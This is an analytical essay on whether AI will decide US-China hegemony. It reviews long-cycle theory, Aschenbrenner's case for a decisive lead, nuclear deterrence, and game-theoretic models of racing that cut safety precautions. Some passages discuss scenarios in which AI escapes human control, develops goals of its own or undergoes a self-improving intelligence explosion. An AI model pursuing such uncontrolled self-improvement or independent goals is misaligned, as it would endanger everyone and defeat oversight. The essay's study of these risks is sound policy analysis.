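# AI as the Next Source of Hegemony: The Argument for a Race and Its Effect on Safety

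## How a theory of great powers entered the debate on AI

Hegemony is the position of one state strong enough to set the main rules of world politics and trade. Many scholars say Britain held this position in the nineteenth century and the United States held it after 1945. They call the replacement of one leading power by another hegemonic succession. Since about 2017, a growing number of American officials, executives and writers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will determine the next succession or prevent one, and that the United States must therefore stay ahead of China. This is race framing, which presents AI development as a contest that one state will win and the others will lose.

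Arguments for an AI race often conflate two claims that need different evidence. The slower, economic claim is that AI will shift wealth between countries over decades, and that power will follow wealth. The faster, military claim is that a lead of months or a few years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will give one state lasting military dominance. The economic claim has a long history in the study of great powers, and its most elaborate version predates ChatGPT by more than 25 years.

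### New industries, navies and world wars

In *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), the political scientists George Modelski and William R. Thompson argued that surges of economic innovation, closely linked to global wars, determine which state leads the world. In their account, history moves in long cycles of roughly a century, and in each cycle one power rises to leadership and then declines.

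Each cycle is driven by a leading sector, a new, fast-growing industry. According to the theory, the country that dominates this industry early becomes the leading power. In *Energy, K-Waves, Lead Economies, and Their Interpretation/Implications*, Thompson (2012) describes the growth of such industries as an S-shaped curve, which climbs quickly and then flattens as the technology becomes routine. The country that introduces the technology has it nearly to itself for a time, so its producers earn monopoly profits. This is a first-mover advantage, the gain from being first to develop a technology. Diffusion, the spread of the technology to other possible users, gradually reduces this advantage. Clusters of these industries produce Kondratieff waves, swings in economic growth that last forty to sixty years.

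Each leader has at least two waves of new industries, with a war between them. The first wave puts a country at the top of the world's technological ranking, which unsettles the other states near the top and makes a global war among them more likely. Profits from this wave pay for what Thompson calls global reach (once a navy, now air and space power as well) and help hold together a coalition against the most threatening rival. Victory leaves the lead economy richer and most of the other countries that fought exhausted, and wartime mobilisation helps prepare the second wave. The country is at its most powerful during that second wave, but other economies are already catching up.

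Thompson dates the sequence as follows. The years given for each wave are its period of high growth.

| Leading power | First wave | Global war | Second wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Portugal | Guinea gold, 1460–1494 | 1494–1516 | Indian pepper, 1516–1540 |
| Netherlands | Baltic and Atlantic trade, 1560–1580 | 1580–1609 | Eastern trade, 1609–1640 |
| Britain, first term | Asian and American trade, 1660–1688 | 1688–1713 | Asian and American trade, 1713–1740 |
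| Britain, second term | Cotton and iron, 1763–1792 | 1792–1815 | Railways and steam, 1815–1850 |
| United States | Steel, chemicals, electronics, 1873–1914 | 1914–1945 | Motor vehicles, aviation, electronics, 1945–1973 |
| United States again? | Information industries, 2000–2030 | No entry | "?", 2050–2080 |

Britain's second term is an example of this mechanism. Cotton and iron took shape as new industries between 1740 and 1763 and grew fast until 1792. Britain then fought revolutionary and Napoleonic France for more than two decades, with enough surplus to pay for a navy and support allies on land. Modelski (1995), in *The Evolution of Global Politics*, finds that the winner of every global war emerged with at least half of the world's sea power, which let it control shipping and "lock in" the post-war settlement. After 1815 that settlement included the Concert of Europe, an arrangement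 for consultation among the great powers, and a step towards freer trade. Railways and steam were the second wave of new industries. The rise took 110 years, from the beginnings of the cotton industry to the end of the railway boom. British energy use per head in 1900 was 5.87 times its 1800 level. But by 1850 other economies were about to take the lead, and Britain, heavily committed to coal and without large oil reserves at home, was slow to switch to electricity. RAND, an American research organisation, gives a similar account of Britain and adds that not every country suited to the demands of its era gained as much.

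Modelski lists four necessary conditions for leadership: forces with global reach, a lead economy, an open society, and responsiveness to global problems. A challenger with a big economy and a large army can therefore still fail, as Spain, France and Germany did.

For any new technology, the theory predicts a sequence of generation-long phases, with leadership lasting a few decades after the decisive war. It also predicts that the leader will help to undo its own lead. Thompson and Rafael Reuveny found that growth in the leader's new sectors raised its national growth, which raised world growth, which in turn slowed the leader's growth. Modelski's timetable puts the next contest for leadership between 2026 and 2050. He did not think it had to be a war, and he expected the leader's role to pass gradually to a federal global organisation.

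The evidence for these predictions is thin. There are only five completed terms in five centuries, the earliest "sectors" are trade routes and commodities, and scholars who draw up such a table already know which states won. Thompson concedes that the evidence is much stronger after the late eighteenth century and that most scholars of world politics do not accept the programme's assumptions. He also denies that a lead economy brings world hegemony. In his view, it gives a state an opportunity to shape the rules of long-distance trade and politics, and that opportunity was far greater for the United States in 1945 than for Portugal in 1517. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since challenged the central mechanism, arguing that spreading a technology matters more than dominating the industry that makes it.

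AI barely figures in Thompson's own statements of the theory. The 2012 article mentions it once, in a table borrowed from another scholar, as an emerging technology alongside biotechnology and space transport. Ten years later, *American Global Pre-Eminence* (Thompson 2022) included a chapter on the Sino-American rivalry, but none of its ten chapter titles mentions AI, and Thompson asks there whether a single state can still lead the world. His interest had moved to energy. *Racing to a Renewable Transition?* (Thompson and Zakhirova 2017) links Dutch leadership to peat, British to coal and American to petroleum, which makes the move away from petroleum the development to watch.

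Other people have connected AI to growth waves. In *Will America Ride the Next Wave of Innovation and Growth*, a 2025 IGCC interview, Mark Schwartz of the University of Virginia discusses whether AI and clean energy could start a new wave while the United States and China compete over standards. Brookings' *Who will lead in the age of artificial intelligence?* compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and cites a forecast that it will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030.

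### The slow claim and the fast claim in policy

Those comparisons support only the economic claim. In them, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can use and improve across most of the economy. A country that adopts such a technology a few years late loses some income and influence but can still catch up.

The military claim depends on a different chain of events. First comes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. AI systems then take over the work of improving AI, and capability grows so fast that it becomes an intelligence explosion. Whoever started slightly ahead soon holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) is the best-known argument of this kind. In Modelski and Thompson's theory, a lead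 shrinks because other countries learn the technology, whereas in this argument the lead grows until learning no longer helps. Thompson's table, even if every row is correct, therefore gives no reason to think that a six-month lead in AI would matter for long.

The main policy texts divide roughly along this line. China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. A target thirteen years away fits the slow claim. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has since likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

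The US National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Its members asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. They were thinking of war, but these measures suit a long competition in budgets and supply chains, and would make sense even if no one ever reached superintelligence.

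The fast claim came closest to being stated openly in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI, after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The comparison may refer only to money and scale, but a national programme to get to AGI first is easiest to justify if AGI, like the bomb, would give its first owner a military edge.

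The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan uses the language of the fast claim, but most of its policies fit the slow claim. Its first line puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Digital Watch's *AI race shows diverging paths for China and the US* describes the plan as a race whose single winner gains economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Yet the plan's main route to dominance is the wide adoption of American technology, with fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction and more government purchasing. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a contest for market share consistent with Modelski and Thompson's theory.

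Neither China's plan nor the Action Plan cites the two theorists. American advocates of racing have taken their history mostly from the Cold War. In the months after China's plan appeared, a sponsored article by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the contest to the space race. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer spoke of a "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder 2026, *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*). *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews a literature built on the Cold War parallel. The policy texts share with long-cycle theory an inference from leadership in a technology to leadership of the world, but they leave out the slow steps in between, which in the theory involve allies and a generation of war.

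### Who spread the race story

"When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and his co-authors Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the story's spread, beginning with the American reaction to China's 2017 plan. Liu, a journalist, presented much of the material in the Transformer article. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that the company could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

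Palantir and Scale AI, which stood to win defence contracts, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The department's request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Over the same period, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. By 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the coming Action Plan and tied every proposal to it, including looser copyright rules for training data. Companies and investors also used the story of a race with China to argue against AI regulation.

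A second group had less obvious commercial motives. Researchers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and from the circle around the 2021 commission joined the Biden administration and helped design its 2022 controls on chip exports to China. After ChatGPT appeared, many in that policy world came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for an "entente" of allied countries that would scale up quickly while denying rivals advanced chips. The Trump administration later cited the same race to argue for selling American chips abroad.

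The evidence consists of testimony, advertisements, white papers and lobbying, set beside the money and policies that the speakers sought. Liu adds interviews with China specialists. This evidence establishes who made the argument in public and who stood to gain. It is weaker on motive, and weaker still on whether the story caused any policy that rivalry with China would not have produced anyway. A history of people who promoted the race also tends to leave out those who had the same interests and stayed quiet. The export controls fit poorly with a simple account of self-interest, since they cost Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, sales that it fought to keep.

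Liu grants that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and what officials said in private is good evidence for this. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage from a January 2025 Axios report that Biden's senior advisers were "unusually blunt" behind closed doors, saying that every move aimed to keep China from getting there first. People who use a threat only as a slogan have little reason to press it harder in private.

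The critics Hashim and Liu both have ties to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and it supports the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It also funded CSET and RAND, which both appear in the story as sources of the race argument, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Transformer discloses these ties, which if anything would have encouraged gentler treatment here.

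Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a stronger claim in an earlier paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Chinese policy gives his view considerable support. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has made no concerted move to gather computing power in one place, as a state AGI programme would require. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want AGI, but they are working with far less money than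 American companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

Some analysts read Beijing differently. Henrietta Levin of CSIS, in Gulf News' *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*, sees growing agreement in Washington and Beijing that success in AI could be the dominant factor in their rivalry. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers. Much of this disagreement disappears when competing for economic gains is separated from racing for a decisive strategic advantage. China plainly competes for the economic gains from AI, and its planners compare the technology to steam power. The evidence that its government is racing for a decisive strategic advantage is much weaker, and that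 is the race Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a fiction.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Washington has not raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, but that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel threatened and respond in kind.

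## Aschenbrenner's case that the free world must win

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the military claim in June 2024, in a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". The argument of the chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", has six steps:

1. Superintelligence will speed up military research so much that decades of progress take a few years.
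2. A lead of one to three years, perhaps even of months, will therefore be decisive, including against a rival with nuclear weapons.
3. China can compete, by building more power capacity than the United States and stealing the algorithms.
4. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent.
5. Arms-control treaties would fail, because any state that broke out of one could win outright.
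6. Democracies therefore need a lead of about two years. They can spend part of it on safety, and offer their rivals a deal once it is clear who will win.

Nearly all of this argument depends on a short lead being decisive. If it is not, a state would gain little by cheating on a treaty, and Chinese competition in AI would be a more ordinary problem.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human, inventing weapons day and night. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much their work could matter in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had plenty of time to dig in, and attacking a dug-in army normally takes three to five times as many troops. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in numbers, but it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while killing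 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis and destroying more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

He then claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If military technology advances at *r* times its normal speed, a lead of *L* years equals *r* × *L* years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner expects a century of progress in under a decade. Rounding that to ten years makes *r* 10, so a lead of two to three years equals the 20 to 30 years that he credits to the coalition. If progress only doubles in speed, the same lead equals four to six years, and the Gulf War is not evidence that a lead of that length would be decisive.

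| Speed of progress | Six-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead | Three-year lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times normal | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 5 times | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 10 times | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 20 times | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |

So the conclusion depends on how much AI speeds up progress. Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But five years is longer than the lead in question, and a country could be two years ahead while progress was still only two or three times its normal speed.

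The rate also has to apply to weapons that soldiers actually have. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection that RAND published. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American military can take more than a year to accredit an AI model, and that it reportedly planned recent operations against Iran with one that was 20 months old. If both sides faced the same fixed delay, the gap between them would not change. But a limit on how much new technology an army can absorb each year would shrink the gap, because *r* would fall to the pace that factories and training allowed.

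Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down, but replies that a decisive advantage needs no "godlike advances". He also expects robots to take over all labour. He thinks economies could then grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader could overwhelm its rival with drones and interceptors. This growth is weaker support for his case. At 30% a year, a two-year head start would make a country's economy about 1.7 times as large as it would otherwise be, which is a big advantage but far smaller than 3,000 tanks to 31.

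His claim about a lead of only months requires a different mechanism, since six months at ten times the normal speed would bring only five years of progress. He argues that in a fast intelligence explosion, a few months could separate systems roughly as capable as people from far more capable ones, which could perhaps shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new tank. The Gulf War does not show whether such an attack would work.

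### Whether a lead would defeat nuclear weapons

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip in and sabotage the weapons, and robot factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. At the same rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through.

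Fearon thinks neither a disarming first strike nor a near-perfect defence is likely. To disarm a country with well-hidden forces, an attacker has to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and buried cache at about the same time. That takes thousands of steps, any of which can fail, and no one can rehearse the whole operation. He does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success.

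The defender can make the problem harder in many ways. It can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and give its commanders printed tables of random codes. If missile defences improve, it can build hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities by the routes that drug traffickers use. If new sensors make submarines easy to find at sea, China could keep its missile submarines in Lake Qinghai. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield can stop.

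A state that can still destroy a few cities is very hard to coerce. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy but faces no real prospect of being invaded.

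Fearon's argument has a difficulty with time, because countermeasures take years to build and, on Aschenbrenner's account, the follower will not have years. Fearon acknowledges that delays could matter, and that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly strengthen conventional forces for a while. But most of his countermeasures need no advanced AI, so China could start building them long before anyone had superintelligence. Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define a capability that no one can yet conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

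They are right that Fearon cannot rule out a disarming strike. But Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China's leaders to believe that such a strike would work. Otherwise, they have no reason to accept the terms he wants to offer them.

### Whether China is racing

In 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that China would start racing once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", and he thought it had the means. Chinese factories could already make older-generation chips that he judged two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's. He expected electricity to limit the largest training clusters more than chips would. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American laboratories had better algorithms, an advantage that might soon be equivalent to a cluster ten or even a hundred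 times larger. But he thought China could easily steal those algorithms, because the laboratories' security was weak and the key recipes could be explained in a one-hour call.

Aschenbrenner was right about electricity. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a committee of Congress, Chan (2026) says China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone. But a lack of chips has held China back more than Aschenbrenner expected. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of the country, and Chan considers the shortage of advanced production lines its main bottleneck. Chinese companies also have less money to invest. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. As for algorithms, American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of training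 on the outputs of American models on a large scale. Chan takes this seriously but finds that the same laboratories also make real innovations, so better security would protect only part of the American lead.

China's total computing capacity for AI had reached 2,185 exaflops (quintillions of calculations per second) by the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Because this is a national total, it better measures how much AI Chinese industry can use than how large a model any one laboratory could train.

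The Chinese government also says it wants AI used in industry. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and that the AI+ Initiative is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, prioritizes robots and other AI in the physical world, and a new $138 billion state venture fund targets the same technologies. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures", but chiefly to make China independent in semiconductors, the only field where Chan sees a Chinese Manhattan Project.

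Party writers argue something similar. Yang (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), calls AI a new "tool of production" and warns that mystifying it could lead to strategic misjudgement. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, finds officials preoccupied with spreading AI through the economy in a form they can monitor and steer.

Official documents could hide a secret programme, but the Chinese government's policy on chips is harder to reconcile with one. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing made its companies seek approval to buy them. According to Graylin's account from the spring of 2026, Nvidia seemed not to have sold any. A government that believed it could lose everything through a few months' delay would probably have let its laboratories buy all the chips they could, even if it also wanted its own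 chip industry.

But Chinese interest in superintelligence has grown during 2026. In January, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue in the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, discussed why the world was paying attention to it. *China Unveils Massive '15th Five-Year Plan' Strategy Targeting AI, Quantum Tech* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reported that in the autumn China's science ministry listed "AI scientist" platforms among its priorities, beside nuclear fusion and synthetic biology. Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion begins with automated research. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes that company leaders now speak openly of AI that improves itself. The AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

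The same post describes a mid-November article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, which warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026), published by The News International, reports that in September Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power. Aschenbrenner had considered whether the Party might restrict AI for this reason, and wrote that he "wouldn't count on it". If Chinese officials are waking up to AGI, some of them are noticing its dangers first. He could still be right, because officials who fear a technology may also want to control it. But two and a half years after he wrote, there is little sign of the all-out effort that he told Americans to assume.

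### Permanent dictatorship and broken treaties

Aschenbrenner wants democracies to win mainly because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts. A robot army and police force loyal to one person would end both threats, and AI systems could monitor every citizen for dissent. He insists that he is not simply assuming that Western values are better. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants societies that can still discover and correct their mistakes.

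Any government that had these tools could use them at home, even if another got them first. A Chinese government that reached superintelligence two years after the United States could still use it to police China. The deal Aschenbrenner has in mind would even guarantee China noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. An American victory on those terms might keep a dictatorship from ruling the world but would do little to keep one from becoming permanent in China.

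Aschenbrenner finds the idea of a treaty to slow everyone down "fanciful". In a note, he argues that the arms-control treaties of the 1980s were stable because they left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. If both had cut their arsenals to almost nothing, or if the technology had been changing quickly, one secret programme could have put the side that cheated far ahead. If a few months' lead in AGI proved decisive, a pause would be just as unstable.

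Aschenbrenner's claim that treaties must fail holds only if a state can hide its cheating. His own figures make that look difficult, since nobody could build a 100-gigawatt cluster in secret. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage would base verification on the fact that advanced chips come from a handful of suppliers and large data centres are easy to see. He admits that inspectors might know where the machines were without knowing what they were doing. A state could therefore break out of a treaty using clusters it had built openly for other work, so Aschenbrenner's worry is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that treaties must fail. In November 2026 Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs notes that China's own record of their meeting adds little detail.

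### Spending the lead

Aschenbrenner has given up on treaties and hopes instead for a large lead. He thinks a country in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have to stop for six months to make sure it could control its systems, or move much of its computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead could not, and would almost certainly race on, "no holds barred", for fear of its rival. He considers this tight race the most dangerous case, because safety would get no time, both sides would keep inventing weapons that upset deterrence, and even the winner might find the victory "pyrrhic".

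With a long lead, the United States could wait until its victory was certain, then offer China and other adversaries noninterference and the peaceful uses of superintelligence if they accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. Dario Amodei's "entente" proposal, in the essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024), is similar. Once a coalition of democracies was ahead, perhaps only temporarily, it would use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot, until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing.

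Aschenbrenner's precedent is the control of nuclear weapons, where the United States offered help with civilian technology in exchange for non-proliferation. The dates do not fit his plan very well. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, almost two decades after the Soviet Union got the bomb, and the Soviet Union helped negotiate its terms.

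The argument also counts the same time twice, as time for safety work and as an advantage over China. If progress runs at ten times its normal speed, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of ordinary progress, the low end of the technological lead that Aschenbrenner attributes to the Gulf War coalition. If the leader pauses for six months to work on safety while its rival continues, its lead shrinks to 18 months, worth 15 years. The pause therefore reduces the leader's ability to dominate China, and the deal depends on China believing that it is beaten.

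Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China would wait for the offer. They say Aschenbrenner assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate China or disarm it at an acceptable cost. They do not regard such a war as certain, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. But a visible intelligence explosion could change officials' minds. Aschenbrenner writes in a note that states will have a "big incentive" to disable enemy clusters before the leader's lead becomes permanent. China would accept terms only once it saw that it was losing, which is also when it would have most reason to attack. Karl Mueller, in the Perry World House collection, gives one reason why China might hold back. Its leaders may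 be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and put them to better use.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that an American monopoly could produce a dictator in America. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, but he trusts the American constitution to prevent that. The constitution relies partly on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, and robots built to obey would not refuse.

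Finally, they object that leaders may not spend the time on safety at all. The Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" but, in their view, has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control, and in early 2025 it dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI. The talk of guardrails with Xi suggests that Trump's attitude may be changing, although an agreement in principle does not reduce the United States' lead.

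For now, the United States does not have a two-year lead. In April 2026 Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones, and Graylin puts the gap at two to three months. More computing power might widen the gap once AI systems do most of the research. Until then, the two countries are much closer to the tight race Aschenbrenner warned about than to the comfortable lead he recommends.

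## How racing and race talk can weaken caution and cooperation

Aschenbrenner feared that a country only two months ahead would neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presented a mathematical version of that worry eleven years before his essay. It models a contest to build the first powerful AI between teams that could be companies or countries.

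### Why a narrow lead leaves little room for safety

Each team has a capability, meaning how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster for everyone.

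A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

- Let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
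- Take more risk and win. The follower has to cut its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so this is worth about *s* − Δ.

If winning is worth more than losing, the follower cuts its precautions, the leader cuts its own to get back in front, and so on. They stop when the two are worth the same, which happens when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*). The leader's safety level *s* is then its lead Δ divided by enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

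With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The follower could still win by cutting its safety to 0.6, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way is worth 0.6 to it and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.8 × 0.75).

| Leader's safety level | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
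| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Lead of 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Lead of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both Aschenbrenner, who wants a larger lead, and critics of racing, who want less enmity, can use this result, because doubling the lead lowers the risk of disaster exactly as much as halving enmity. But Aschenbrenner wants the lead because he thinks defeat could mean permanent dictatorship, and that belief puts enmity close to 1. At that level, a team needs a lead of 0.8 for an 80% chance of avoiding disaster.

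Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but in their derivation only the follower's enmity affects the leader's safety level. If America leads, its safety level depends on how much China fears an American victory. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits would reduce that fear. In the model, the offer helps only if China believes it during the race, but Aschenbrenner wants to make it once victory is certain.

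More competitors also raise the risk when teams know each other's capabilities, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The race is safer when teams know less about capabilities. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 83% if they know each other's capability and 75% if neither knows even its own.

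These percentages are illustrations, and nobody has measured a country's enmity. Armstrong and colleagues note that their model leaves out differences in enmity, uncertainty about how safe a system is, and changes over time. Their teams cannot spy, sign a treaty or attack each other, and a working AI is never dangerous in its owner's hands. They also assume that precautions always slow a team down, and they exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Real officials might have that preference. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare the danger to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

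States have taken large risks in earlier races. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and how criminals stole and used cyberweapons built by the American government.

### Whether the winner would be safe

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider attacks and abuses of power, which the earlier model leaves out. They accept the two premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that, if both are true, a race makes a preventive attack and loss of control more likely and concentrates power at home.

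Aschenbrenner himself wrote that rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. China could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional weapons, and gamble that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the trailing states regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

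They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there is no Chinese project to beat. The United States might hide its progress, which would be very hard because the work requires so much construction and electricity. Or China might expect to win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China will keep up if it can steal the research, and an attack will look more attractive to China if it can't.

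This part of the argument has two weaknesses. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security rather than dominance, which excludes the possibility that a government races in the hope of finishing before its rival understands the stakes. The premises also give China a motive to attack without making an attack likely. A rational China would weigh the danger of attacking a nuclear power, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project. But the paper also points out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

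The argument about loss of control follows more directly. For a lead to be decisive, capability has to grow too fast for anyone else to catch up. Engineers would have very little time to check whether controls that worked on one system still work on a much stronger one. Katzke and Futerman don't quantify this risk, but someone who expects AI to improve fast enough to disarm a nuclear power can't also count on having enough time for safety work.

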